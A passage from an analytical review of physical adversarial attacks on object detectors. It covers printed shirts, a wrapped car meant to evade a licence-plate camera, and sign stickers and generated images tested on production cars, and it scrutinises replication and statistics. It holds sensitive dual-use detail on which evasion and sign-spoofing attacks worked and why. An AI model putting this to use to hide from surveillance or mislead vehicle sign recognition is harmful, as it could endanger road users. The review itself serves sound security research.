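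Elsewhere the paper reports 79 per cent for AdvSerial on Faster R-CNN, against 20 to 30 per cent for the older patterns, and says all of them were computed on YOLOv2. That is hard to reconcile with the maximum of 29.90 per cent for YOLO patterns. If the 79 per cent belongs to a pattern computed on Faster R-CNN itself, the paper is comparing a white-box attack with seven transferred ones, and most of AdvSerial's lead on that detector may disappear in a like-for-like comparison.

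Wu and colleagues had found the opposite in their digital tests. Their YOLOv2 patch lowered one version of Faster R-CNN to 21.5, slightly further than that model's own patch did, while patches from Faster R-CNN had much less effect on YOLOv3. On printed posters, however, the same version of Faster R-CNN was the most robust of the models they tried. Sweatshirts with the YOLOv2 pattern succeeded about half the time against YOLOv2 and transferred poorly to other detectors.

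Patches made for classifiers carry over even less. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches not optimised for detectors lowered Faster R-CNN's mean average precision from 36.88 to 33.62. Adding image noise lowered it to 20.89, but without a test of noise alone, that drop cannot be attributed to the patches. These tests were also digital.

Transformers, which relate distant parts of an image to one another more directly than convolutional networks do, give mixed results. The two transformer detectors discussed here, D-DETR and RT-DETR, are too few to establish a rule. Huang's patterns computed on D-DETR reached about 74 per cent on YOLO models, while YOLO patterns reached between 16.19 and 61.90 per cent on D-DETR. In the 2024 comparison by Bayer and colleagues, however, patches from RT-DETR were among the worst at transferring, and RT-DETR resisted patches from YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 comparatively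 well.

None of these studies tests an old published patch on a general vision-language model. In the nearest test, *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) rendered new decals on vehicle roofs seen from the air and tested them on CLIPSeg, a model that marks whatever part of an image matches a text prompt. With the prompt "a car", one decal made CLIPSeg fail on 56 per cent of the vehicles it had found without a decal, while an ordinary design of the same size made it fail on 33 per cent. With "a parked car", the figures were 55 and 37 per cent. With "a vehicle seen from above", CLIPSeg found no vehicles even without a decal, so the attack could not be tested. Because results depend on the prompt, any replication on such a model has to record its exact wording.

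### Repeating the calculation with new seeds

An optimiser starts from random numbers, so two runs of the same method produce two different patches. Shrestha and colleagues show how much this can matter. Their main comparison used two decals that shared all 17 recorded settings except the permitted colours. One decal used evenly spaced colours, and the other used only colours that their printer could reproduce, which they had measured by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours.

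In a single run, the printable decal performed better on all six conventional segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image with one of a fixed set of classes. The team then repeated both calculations with two more seeds. The table gives the printable decal's lead in attack success rate, in percentage points, on rendered images.

| Segmentation model | Lead in the single run | Mean lead over three seeds | Do the two decals' ranges overlap? |
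|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | +10.1 | +12.0 | No |
| SegFormer-B0 | +2.6 | +4.1 | No |
| SegFormer-B2 | +0.4 | +0.5 | No |
| FCN-R50 | +0.6 | +2.5 | Yes |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | +1.2 | +1.0 | Yes |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | +0.2 | −0.3 | Yes |

Of the six original wins, three held up, two became undecided and one reversed. The three that held up are tentative because an exact test with three seeds on each side cannot give a p-value below 0.10. The seeds changed only the decals, not the models or images.

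If an old patch in the transfer results above does a few points worse on a new detector than on its predecessor, the difference may come from that particular patch rather than from the detectors. Some teams check for this. Yan and colleagues ran TriPatch with four seeds against YOLOv5 and got similar results each time. Huang and colleagues repeated their calculation three times on YOLOv5n, with a spread of well under one percentage point. But each check used only one detector, and a patch with stable results on one detector may still vary in how well it transfers to others.

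A control of the same size matters as much as the seeds. In the decal study, raw success rates on the four detectors were 2.9 to 6.8 per cent, but an ordinary design on the roof already produced rates of 1.1 to 4.9 per cent. That accounts for about a third to nine-tenths of the raw figure, depending on the detector and the decal.

Shrestha's team also found that a failed optimisation had made one kind of transformer look resistant to such attacks. When they computed a decal directly against the transformer UPerNet-Swin-T, it succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time, against 0.3 per cent for the ordinary design. But the optimiser's error had risen by 8 per cent during the run, when it should have fallen. After they changed the formula and the way the optimiser chose colours, a new decal succeeded 5.9 per cent of the time.

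Finally, they printed a decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each vehicle with and without it. In 21 pairs of photographs, the distance matched the simulated altitudes, and the detector found the vehicle with the decal every time. It missed a vehicle with the decal only once, in a shot taken from closer than that range. With so few trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, so the result is consistent with the 12.1 per cent that the simulation had predicted.

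## Published patterns reprinted on clothing and cars

Most of the re-runs above were done only on a computer. For the last of the four experiments in the 2023 paper, Niederhut printed three other teams' patterns on shirts and filmed a person wearing each one. YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN detected the wearer in every frame, just as they did when the person wore a plain checkerboard shirt. Two of the three teams had reported that their own shirts worked about half the time. But Niederhut had copied the patterns from screenshots of figures in the teams' papers, so it is unclear whether the shirts failed because of the original patterns or because of his copies.

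### What the original teams reported

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, designed a pattern to keep working when cloth wrinkles. They filmed people walking in a shirt printed with a checkerboard, recorded how the corners of the squares shifted from frame to frame, and bent the trial pattern in the same way while optimising it. They also printed 960 colour samples on a T-shirt and photographed them with an iPhone, so that they could optimise the pattern using the colours a camera would record on cloth.

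In phone videos of people walking, YOLOv2 missed the wearer of the finished shirt in 57 per cent of frames and Faster R-CNN in 47 per cent. Outdoors, the figures were 47 and 42 per cent. Niederhut, citing the 2019 preprint, gives 63 and 52 per cent instead of the 57 and 47 per cent in the July 2020 version. The team seems to have computed a separate pattern for each detector. In digital tests, a pattern made for one detector fooled the other in only 10 to 13 per cent of frames.

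Wu and colleagues' "invisibility cloak" sweatshirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time but did poorly against other detectors. They photographed eight versions at ten locations, taking 40 photographs of each shirt.

In *InvisibiliTee*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) covered a whole shirt with their pattern so that it would work from any camera angle. Their results are nearly all digital. A pattern computed on Faster R-CNN cut that detector's average precision from 0.564 to 0.007, but cut YOLOv3's only from 0.601 to 0.512. They also had a shirt made from printed fabric and show a man wearing it, undetected, as he walks from a car park into a building, although Niederhut writes that they tested no printed version. They give no success rate for the shirt, so there is no printed result to replicate.

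### Nine failures, two contradictions

Niederhut zoomed in on each paper's PDF until the figure filled the window, then took a screenshot. Niederhut placed the T-shirt pattern on the front of a white shirt as a rectangle 38 centimetres by 20, and enlarged the cloak pattern to the full height of a long-sleeved shirt, mirroring it onto the sleeves. For InvisibiliTee, Niederhut took the first of several patterns in a figure, one that Li's team had computed on Faster R-CNN, and centred it on each panel of a T-shirt.

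The wearer stood on a residential pavement 2 metres from a Google Pixel 7 held at chest height, and turned about 20 degrees to each side. Each clip lasted about six seconds and gave roughly 200 frames. The attack success rate, the share of frames with no person detected at a confidence threshold of 0.4, was zero for every shirt on every detector. The table gives the detectors' average confidence in detecting the wearer.

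| Shirt | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard (control) | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Adversarial T-shirt | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Invisibility Cloak | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| InvisibiliTee | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

Of the nine failures, only those of the T-shirt and the cloak on YOLOv2 clearly contradict the original papers. The T-shirt's failure on Faster R-CNN would also contradict the original result if Niederhut had copied the pattern made for that detector, but the patterns Xu and colleagues display at the start of their paper were made for YOLOv2. InvisibiliTee's failure on Faster R-CNN conflicts with a very strong digital result, though nobody had measured how much of that effect survived printing. In the other five cases, the original team had either reported a weak effect or never tried that detector.

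The confidence scores show that some of the copies had an effect. On Faster R-CNN, the cloak lowered the average score from 0.98 to 0.73. This was a little under half the 0.58 drop needed to count as a success at Niederhut's threshold, so the success rate does not reflect it. Niederhut found the drop surprising because Wu's team had computed the pattern on YOLOv2. It is less surprising given Wu's own digital tests, in which the YOLOv2 patch hurt the same type of Faster R-CNN slightly more than that model's own patch did. The 0.84 score on YOLOv2 is stranger, because a bad print would be expected to weaken the pattern on both detectors, yet this copy failed completely on the one it was made for.

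The smaller differences are less reliable because Niederhut filmed one person once in each shirt, and the 200 frames from a six-second clip are nearly identical. Niederhut also mentions that the season had changed since the earlier experiments. The control's score on YOLOv2 is the same in the first and last experiments, which suggests that Niederhut reused the old control clip. If so, a change in light may account for some of the drop from 0.83 to 0.75. Light probably doesn't explain the cloak's result on Faster R-CNN, since the T-shirt copy still scored 0.95 on that detector.

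YOLOv3's scores are of little use here because the network's last step compresses all high scores to just below 1. A pattern can therefore change the internal score considerably without changing the second decimal place of the final score.

### The threshold

Xu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7, which makes hiding much easier than Niederhut's 0.4. It is possible to estimate roughly what the copied T-shirt would have scored under their rule. Niederhut gives a 95 per cent margin of ±0.01 around the average of 0.75. For 200 frames, that implies a standard deviation between frames of about

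$$\sigma \approx \frac{0.01 \times \sqrt{200}}{1.96} \approx 0.07$$

If the scores follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the frames fall below 0.7. The same calculation for the control shirt puts about 4 per cent of frames below 0.7. This is close to the result from Xu's team, whose detectors found over 97 per cent of people in normal clothes at that threshold.

The copied T-shirt might therefore have achieved about 25 per cent on YOLOv2 by the original team's standard, compared with 47 per cent for the original outdoors. The estimate is loose, since the rounding of ±0.01 alone allows anything from under 10 per cent to about 33 per cent. Even so, much of the gap between "about half" and "zero" may come from the threshold. The threshold does not explain the cloak's result on YOLOv2, because its wearer scored slightly higher than the person in the control shirt.

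Li's team measured average precision, which also falls when a detector draws its box in the wrong place. Wu and colleagues saw a similar effect with their sweatshirts. The detector often found the wearer but drew several boxes, each covering part of the person, so average precision fell further than expected from the success rate. Niederhut thinks this difference in measures also explains why earlier papers reported better transfer between models.

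### Size, resolution and printing

Niederhut's own shirts provide evidence on the other possible causes. In the first experiment, Niederhut used Thys's method and 130 photographs of people outdoors to compute two patches against YOLOv2. During the calculation, one patch filled 30 per cent of the box around each person and the other filled 20 per cent. Niederhut printed each patch at two sizes, the smaller about half the area of the larger.

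| Share of the box during the calculation | Printed size | Frames in which YOLOv2 missed the wearer | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35 × 25 cm | 43% | 0.33 |
| 30% | 25 × 19 cm | 22% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 25 × 19 cm | 2% | 0.64 |
| 20% | 35 × 25 cm | 0% | 0.70 |

Niederhut concludes that area matters most. For the first patch, halving the area halved the success rate. But the second patch worked slightly better when it was smaller. With only one patch of each kind, the difference between them may be due to chance in the calculation.

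The size of the print is a weak explanation for the failed copies. Niederhut thought that the T-shirt copy looked smaller than the original, but its area of 760 square centimetres is between the two sizes in the table, and the better patch worked at both. The other two copies covered the whole shirt, though their motifs may have been at the wrong scale. Wu and colleagues found that shirts with smaller versions of the YOLOv2 pattern did worse than shirts with larger ones.

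The second experiment produced the repeating pattern that hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 89 per cent of frames. Niederhut computed a small square, tiled it across all the clothing in each training photograph, and combined the results from every copy to adjust the original square. Tiling suited the printer, who could not guarantee where a motif would fall on the finished garment. Each square on the shirt was 8 centimetres across.

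Niederhut then degraded the video frames before giving them to YOLOv2. JPEG compression made little difference, and the success rate was still 74 per cent at 25 per cent quality. Halving the frames' width and height reduced the rate to 79 per cent, and quartering them reduced it to 7 per cent. Niederhut therefore suggests that the figures in the three papers lost resolution when the authors prepared their PDFs. If shrinking typically lowers the success rate by 80 percentage points, an attack that originally worked 40 to 60 per cent of the time would drop to zero.

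I would not carry that number over to a screenshot.

The experiment shrank the whole scene, including the wearer, whereas a low-resolution figure printed at full size loses only fine detail. Li's team also found that fine detail mattered little for most detectors. They recomputed their pattern at 100 by 100 and 50 by 50 pixels instead of 200 by 200, and it transferred to other models about as well as before. On Faster R-CNN itself, average precision rose from 0.007 to 0.126 and 0.174 respectively, still far below the 0.564 without a pattern. These patterns were computed at low resolution rather than reduced to it afterwards, so the comparison isn't exact, but it makes lost resolution a doubtful explanation for a complete failure.

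A difference in colour is a more likely explanation. Xu's team had fitted their pattern to one kind of print as captured by one kind of phone camera, and Niederhut sent a screenshot of it to a different printer. In the digital camouflage study described earlier, changing only the colours removed nearly all of a pattern's effect. Niederhut mentions print quality only briefly, noting that the printer had trouble even with the size of a square.

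For the T-shirt, camera distance probably matters least. Xu and colleagues found that their shirt worked well up to 4 metres away and 20 degrees to the side, and Niederhut stayed within both limits.

The third experiment, on transfer, gives little reason to expect the copies to work on detectors they were not designed for. Niederhut's YOLOv2 pattern never worked on YOLOv3, whose average confidence in detecting the wearer stayed at 1.00. Neither that pattern nor the one computed on YOLOv3 ever hid the wearer from Faster R-CNN. Niederhut had planned a pattern for that detector too, but could not get its code to compile on the available hardware. Since a YOLOv2 pattern printed from its original file can fail on YOLOv3, a screenshot's failure there is very weak evidence that the screenshot was a poor copy.

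### Whether a screenshot is a fair copy

Niederhut's successful shirts serve as a positive control, showing that the printer, phone and threshold could together register a working attack. But Niederhut printed those shirts from the original files and chose the size of the motif by testing several sizes on the training photographs, advantages that the three copied patterns lacked.

Niederhut could have isolated the effect of copying by taking a screenshot of the 89 per cent pattern from the finished PDF, printing it on a shirt and filming it again. The failures of the other three shirts would be much harder to excuse if this one had still worked, and would mean little if it had not. Niederhut could also have looked for better copies, since Li's team, for one, said that its code was public.

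The paper is also inconsistent about how much copying errors matter. Niederhut argues when describing the method that a good patch should survive a loss of fidelity or an error in size, because these had caused only moderate losses in the earlier experiments, but suggests when discussing the results that shrinking alone could have reduced the success rates to zero.

Even a more faithful replication can give a very different result. Xu and colleagues used the code that Thys's team had released to train a patch on their own videos, then printed it on a T-shirt. YOLOv2 missed the wearer in 18 per cent of frames. Niederhut's larger patch, made by much the same method, had a 43 per cent success rate, even though the detection threshold was harder for the attacker. The gap could be because Xu's subjects walked at various distances while Niederhut's stood still, or because Xu's team was using the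 older patch as a baseline for its own.

The experiment is therefore a weak replication of the original shirts. It is a better test of whether someone can print a pattern from a paper and expect to be hidden, and with these three patterns they could not. Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, report that advocates had approached several of them hoping to use such attacks in high-risk situations. They argue that publishing attacks without representative trials can cause harm. Niederhut cites their work and admits to filming only colleagues.

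Other printed clothing has done better. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (Zhou et al., 2025) reports that printed garments reliably hid their wearers indoors and outdoors. A reviewer for the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* walked past an off-the-shelf surveillance camera undetected in garments from two commercial brands.

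Tests of such products can also use a different kind of system from the one the designers used. Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reports that the face recognition company NtechLab ran a demonstration video from the clothing brand Cap_able through its software and detected every face. The designers had tested their clothes with YOLO, which detects whole people and objects, so NtechLab's result does not contradict theirs. But the result matters to customers who bought the clothes to avoid face recognition.

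### The Toyota and the licence-plate camera

In 2026 a similar pattern appeared on a car. Bill Swearingen, an American security researcher, runs noRecognition, a project that trains a model to generate patterns against camera software. In June, Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026) reported that testing printed fabric in front of physical cameras was still a goal. By August he had run 31.7 million tests, which Fast Company Middle East describes as digital. He told reporters that his model had produced patterns that defeated all 11 open-source detection algorithms he had tried.

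That month, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, he announced that one of the patterns had worked on the road. He had covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in it and driven the car past a camera made by Flock Safety, which supplies automatic licence-plate readers. Carscoops wrote in *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell It Was A Car* (2026) that the camera recorded the car but reportedly did not classify it as one. Bitdefender repeated the claim without the "reportedly", writing that the detection software "logged nothing". Carscoops cautioned that this was a single test and that Donut Media, the YouTube channel that presented the car, had not yet released its video.

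The video, released in September, showed less impressive results. According to Carscoops (2026), the camera identified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with over 90 per cent confidence. Swearingen said the camera saves no photograph when its confidence is below 75 per cent, so the wrap had to push the score under that level. The camera still detected the car when the bodywork was covered, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. When the team also covered the windows, the camera failed to trigger.

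The September video may show the same test that TechSpot reported in August, when it wrote that Swearingen and Donut Media had already driven the wrapped car past the camera and that a video would follow. If so, the August success depended on covering the windows, which neither TechSpot nor Carscoops mentioned at the time. That omission is important because a wrap that blocks the driver's view is hardly usable on the road.

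It is also unclear whether the pattern was responsible. Windows are among the most recognisable parts of a car, so covering them with plain vinyl might have lowered the score too. Wu and colleagues used grey rectangles to check for this kind of effect, but Carscoops describes no equivalent test on the Yaris and does not report how many times the car drove past in each condition. According to Carscoops, Flock's cameras also use details such as the wheels and the car's heat. Those cues presumably remained when the team covered the windows, so they cannot have been enough to trigger the camera by themselves.

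The 75 per cent threshold, which Carscoops attributes to Swearingen rather than to Flock, would also make a detector much easier to evade than Niederhut's threshold of 0.4. Confidence scores from different models are not directly comparable, but the copied cloak's average score of 0.73 on Faster R-CNN would have fallen below Flock's reported threshold.

Swearingen took part in the test, so it was not independent, and he had a commercial interest in the outcome. By the end of August his crowdfunding campaign for patterned clothing had raised more than $130,000, according to the Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*. That month, Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) discussed adversarial clothing in general and warned that "without serious testing, there is no reason to trust the technology".

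Outsiders would struggle to do that testing here. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns private so that camera companies cannot train their models on them. According to Fast Company Middle East, a pattern's exact size is critical to whether it works. If someone printed one of the weaker examples from the project's website and it failed, they would face the same doubts as Niederhut did with the screenshots.

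## Three published sign attacks tested on production cars

Wang and colleagues also worked from published descriptions, but they checked their copies of the attacks before testing them on the road. In a study presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, they asked whether existing sticker and poster attacks could hide road signs from cars on sale in the United States. Earlier researchers had nearly always tested open detectors. A few had tested a real car, but only one model each, and sometimes they didn't name it.

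Wang and colleagues counted only three hiding attacks that had worked in printed form on a model other than the one used to compute them. They chose those three because the attacks seemed most likely to work on a closed system.

### The attacks and their copies

RP2, short for Robust Physical Perturbations, is the method behind the stop-sign stickers in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*.

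SIB comes from Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*. They wanted to disturb the network's early processing of the sign as well as its final score, so they minimised

$$\alpha\, C \;+\; \beta\, p \;+\; \frac{c}{\sum |v - v'|^2}$$

Here *C* is the detector's confidence that a box holds an object, and *p* is the probability that the object is a stop sign. *v* and *v′* are lists of numbers summarising what the network's intermediate layers compute from the clean sign and the altered one, and *α*, *β* and *c* are weights. The last term shrinks as the two lists move apart. With the camera straight ahead and 5 to 25 metres away, using realistic street backgrounds in the training pictures raised the share of frames in which YOLOv3 missed the sign from 31 to 53 per cent, and adding the last term raised it to 60 per cent.

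Jia, Lu and colleagues introduced FTE in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). They added blur and lower resolution to the random changes in the calculation to imitate a camera in a moving car. When they filmed an altered 40 km/h sign from a car driving at 20 to 30 km/h, YOLOv5 missed it in 96.48 per cent of 824 frames.

Wang and colleagues compared their rebuilt versions with the published results, counting the share of frames in which a detector missed the sign:

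| Attack | Rebuilt | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 60.5% | 63.5% |
| SIB | 84.5% | 60.5% |
| FTE | 98.7% | 98.8% |

This is a much better check than Niederhut could make on his screenshots. The SIB copy beat the published figure by 24 points, so a weak copy is an unlikely reason for SIB to fail on a car. But the check covers only models whose internals the attacker can access. An attack on a production car works only if the pattern transfers to the car's own model, and two patterns that hide a sign equally well from an accessible model can still transfer differently.

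I am less convinced by the FTE copy, despite its near-perfect match. In a later evaluation by Wang and colleagues, the rebuilt FTE hid a stop sign from the model used to compute it in only 47.5 per cent of frames. The original work used a Chinese speed-limit sign, and the method may be worse at hiding an American stop sign. Either way, a pattern that fails about half the time on the model it was computed for was unlikely to work on a different one.

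### Ninety drives past a sign

The team tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years and kept their identities partly hidden. They attacked a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign, computing each of the three attacks once against YOLOv5 and once against Faster R-CNN, which gave six patterns per sign. Not every car reads both signs, so the four cars had five sign-reading functions to attack, and the full test had 30 combinations of function and pattern.

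Wang and colleagues drove past the altered sign three times for each combination, at 5 mph on a rooftop car park. They tested on sunny afternoons and used a light meter to keep conditions between 25,000 and 30,000 lux. They counted the attack as a success unless the dashboard showed the correct sign.

The slow speed favours the car because a hiding attack has to keep working for the whole approach. At 5 mph, the car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres, compared with less than 3 seconds at 25 mph. The steady light makes the runs easier to compare, but the results don't cover dusk, rain or a low sun.

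The attack failed on all three drives in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded on all three in the other two. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, which Wang and colleagues call C2, and one of them used an SIB pattern computed on YOLOv5.

FTE fooled none of the four cars, although Jia and colleagues had reported success on a "brand-new 2021 model vehicle" that they did not name. The 2021 car read only speed limits and displayed each limit after passing the sign. It displayed 40 after an ordinary sign but not after the altered one. Jia and colleagues do not say how many times they drove past the signs.

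Wang and colleagues conclude that the original success did not generalise. That is fair, but it does not mean that the original result was wrong. The 2021 car was reading a Chinese sign, and the pattern came from a model trained on photographs of Chinese signs, perhaps similar to those the carmaker had used. The later test changed the car, the sign and the printed pattern. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), which also used a single car, reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial sign-recognition system on the road. The later test contradicts that result even less, because none of the 30 combinations included a recreation of that attack.

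### What three runs can rule out

Wang and colleagues argue that more runs were unnecessary because the three outcomes in each combination were always identical. For any one combination, this is a weak argument. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each drive, independently of the other drives. It then fails three times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)³. The largest *p* for which this still happens one time in twenty is

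$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.63$$

So three failures in three drives are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with an attack that works on 63 per cent of drives. An attack that works half the time would fail on all three drives one time in eight. One that works on a fifth of drives would fail on all three about half the time, and a car that misses a stop sign on one approach in five is a serious problem. The two perfect scores are equally uncertain, since three successes in three drives are compatible with a true rate as low as 37 per cent.

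Ten failures in a row would have lowered the upper limit to 26 per cent, and getting it below 10 per cent takes 29.

The argument is stronger when applied to all 30 combinations together. If every attack had worked on a fifth of drives, only about half of the combinations would have produced three identical outcomes. All 30 did, so most of the true rates must be close to zero or close to one. Pooling the FTE results, which include no successes in 30 drives across ten combinations, puts its average success rate below about 10 per cent. The data still can't show that a particular car is not vulnerable to a particular attack.

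Even these limits assume that each drive is an independent trial. Three drives past the same print on the same roof mostly measure how consistent the car is. They provide little evidence of how the result would change with another print or with a pattern computed from a new random start. In the roof-decal experiments described earlier, a new start could reverse a small difference between two designs.

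The practical case for stopping at three runs is stronger. Testing thirty combinations three times each took 90 drives, and the tester has to take the car away from the site between runs to clear the sign from its memory. Ten runs each would have taken 300 drives. A sensible compromise would have been to use three runs as a first screen, then do another 20 or 30 on the few combinations that mattered most, such as the two successes and FTE on a speed-limit sign.

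### 6.67 per cent against 51.6 per cent

The most quotable result is that the attacks succeeded 6.67 per cent of the time on production cars, compared with 51.6 per cent on the open models in the original papers. The first number is just 2 out of 30. The second is the average of three figures, one from each paper:

| Attack | Figure used | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | Frames in which Faster R-CNN missed a stop sign with stickers outdoors (47 of 249) |
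| SIB | 46.1% | Average of eight outdoor frame rates on other detectors, from 9% to 78% |
| FTE | 89.8% | Average of four frame rates on detectors trained on the same Chinese sign data |

These figures are shares of video frames, whereas the car figure is a share of whole encounters with a sign, and the two can differ greatly. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* assumed that a real system would act on the majority of its predictions. Under that rule, an attack that hides the sign in 46 per cent of the frames on every approach would never succeed, and one that hides it in 90 per cent would always succeed. A car with a different rule would respond differently to the same frames.

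FTE also raises the 51.6 per cent average considerably, since the other two attacks average only 32.5 per cent. Jia and colleagues trained all their detectors on the same pictures "for fairness", which is reasonable when comparing architectures but makes transfer easier than it would be to a detector trained on a carmaker's private data. Within the SIB average, patterns that Zhao and colleagues computed on Faster R-CNN averaged 71 per cent on other detectors outdoors, while those computed on YOLOv3 averaged 21 per cent.

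Wang and colleagues' own results allow a fairer comparison. They ran their rebuilt attacks on six newer open detectors, which missed the sign in 39.1 per cent of frames on average. When they modelled how cars keep a detected sign in memory, the estimated success rate for a whole encounter fell to 12.6 per cent.

So two changes that don't involve production cars account for most of the gap. Rebuilding the attacks and testing them on newer detectors lowers the rate from 51.6 to 39.1 per cent, and counting encounters instead of frames lowers it to 12.6. The rate on the production cars was 6.67 per cent, but 30 combinations are too few to establish a difference between that and 12.6. At a true rate of 12.6 per cent, one would expect about four successes in 30, and would see two or fewer roughly a quarter of the time. This calculation generously treats each combination as an independent trial,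 although the same cars and patterns recur. The study gives good evidence that the published rates overstate the danger to these cars, but hardly any that commercial sign readers resist such patterns better than open detectors do.

UC Irvine's press release (2025) gave nearly the opposite impression, announcing that attacks can make signs undetectable in some vehicles "while making nonexistent signs appear out of nowhere to others". The claim about undetectable signs is true of one function in one car. All 30 combinations were hiding attacks, so the claim about nonexistent signs cannot come from them.

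### The car that missed the stop sign

Wang and colleagues describe certain commercial systems as potentially "much more vulnerable than academic TSR models" (TSR is traffic sign recognition). Whether this is true of C2, the system they have in mind, depends on which figures are compared. C2's two perfect scores, from the best two of the six patterns tried on its stop-sign function, are higher than any of the three averages in the table. Across all six patterns, its success rate is 33 per cent, which is lower than the 39.1 per cent of frames on open detectors but higher than the 12.6 per cent of modelled encounters.

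The two successes suggest, but don't establish, that C2 is unusual among the cars. If two successes fell at random among the 30 combinations, both would land on the same function about one time in six.

If C2 really is weaker, Wang and colleagues could only guess why, since they couldn't tell from the dashboard what model the car runs. Its detector might resemble one of the surrogates. It might also be a small model, chosen to run on cheap hardware. In the comparison of 28 open detectors described earlier, the big YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models were the most resistant to patches from other families. Or the maker might have set a high confidence threshold to avoid false stop-sign warnings, so that a pattern would only need to lower the score slightly. Driving C2 past a sign with plain stickers of the same size would help test whether the pattern matters. If the car missed that sign too, the printed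 pattern would explain little of the attack's success.

The SIB success shows the risk of choosing surrogates by their record on open models. In the original paper, patterns computed on YOLOv3 transferred far worse than those computed on Faster R-CNN. But on C2, a pattern computed on a later YOLO worked three times out of three. An attacker who had followed the published transfer rates and tried only Faster R-CNN would have missed this attack.

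### A later attack on two cars

In November 2025, a team that included two of the same researchers reported a very different result in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Their method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to produce pictures that resemble logos or graffiti but that a detector classifies as a road sign. On two production cars of unnamed brands, the pictures made the display show a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign in 97 per cent of runs.

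They drove past each set-up ten times, with the picture either straight ahead or off to the side, while someone in the back seat watched the display. Ten runs are better than three because a perfect score in ten would put the true rate above 74 per cent, while a perfect score in three would only put it above 37 per cent.

This doesn't overturn the earlier finding, because DiffSign is an appearing attack and the earlier team tested only hiding attacks. A hiding attack must keep working until the car has passed the sign, while an appearing attack may need to work only briefly. DiffSign is also a new method, so its success doesn't show whether RP2, SIB or FTE would have worked on those two cars.

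Ma and colleagues do not report driving the cars past an ordinary picture with similar shapes and colours. In their digital tests with stop signs, the success rate fell furthest without the sign's usual shape (to 62 per cent) or colour (to 69 per cent), compared with 82 per cent without the text. A car might therefore react to any red ring with something inside it. In a survey, 21 per cent of participants thought that a DiffSign image contained a real sign.

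The same paper includes a direct re-run of SIB's appearing attack. Ma and colleagues obtained the original pattern from Zhao and colleagues and pasted it into 1,000 scenes at random sizes and angles. YOLOv3, the model it was made for, detected a stop sign in 98.6 per cent of them. The average over all eight detectors was 17.0 per cent, or about 5 per cent without YOLOv3. Zhao and colleagues had reported that the attack worked in 48 per cent of outdoor frames on Faster R-CNN and 56 per cent on Mask R-CNN, a related two-stage detector.

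The pattern's size might explain the drop. It was at most 150 pixels across in the re-run, and in the original videos it had worked best at close range, where it filled more of the picture. The detectors may also have had different weights from the ones used in 2018, even though they had the same names. Copying errors can't explain the drop, because nobody had to rebuild anything for this test.

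## How a car's memory for signs changes the result

Wang and colleagues also found a feature they call spatial memorisation in three of their four cars. Once the camera detects a sign, the car stores the sign's type and position until it has passed that position. A hiding attack can fail even if the detector misses the sign in most video frames, because a brief detection on the approach puts the sign in memory.

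### The hidden-sign test

The cars' software is closed, so the team inferred the memory from the display. They showed a car a sign for 1 to 3 seconds, hid it, waited 20 to 60 seconds and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. In the example from their conference slides, the stop sign is visible for one second and hidden for one minute.

Ordinary object tracking keeps an object for a much shorter time. A tracker links detections of the same object from frame to frame and drops the object after a set number of frames without a detection. The longest setting in the group's earlier simulations was 40 frames, or two seconds at 20 frames a second. At that rate, a minute is 1,200 frames. The carmakers presumably tied the sign memory to a place because signs do not move and a passing lorry can block the view of them.

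The car's memory can also distort the results of repeated runs. If the car stays near the site between runs, a sign detected on the first run may still be in memory on later ones, so one failure of a hiding attack, or one success of an appearing attack, can be counted several times. To prevent this, Wang's team drove the car away between runs, as Ma and colleagues later did with DiffSign.

### Scoring a whole encounter

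A success rate counted in frames takes no account of this memory, so Wang's team proposed two measures that do. Suppose the camera can detect the sign over the last *d* metres, the car travels at speed *v*, and *t* is the shortest view the car needs to memorise a sign. The approach then divides into *m* = *d*/(*vt*) intervals, each just long enough for the car to memorise the sign. If *f*<sub>i</sub> is the attack's success rate in interval *i*, the predicted success rates for the whole encounter are

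$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{m} f_i \qquad\qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{m} (1 - f_i)$$

SysHA applies to hiding attacks, which have to work in every interval, so it multiplies the rates for each interval. SysAA applies to appearing attacks, which need to work in only one interval. The product on the right of its formula is the chance that an appearing attack fails in every interval.

A hiding attack that works 50 per cent of the time in each of five intervals succeeds in 3.1 per cent of encounters (0.5⁵), because it must work in all five. An appearing attack with the same rate needs to work in only one, so it succeeds in 96.9 per cent. Counting frames would give 50 per cent for both.

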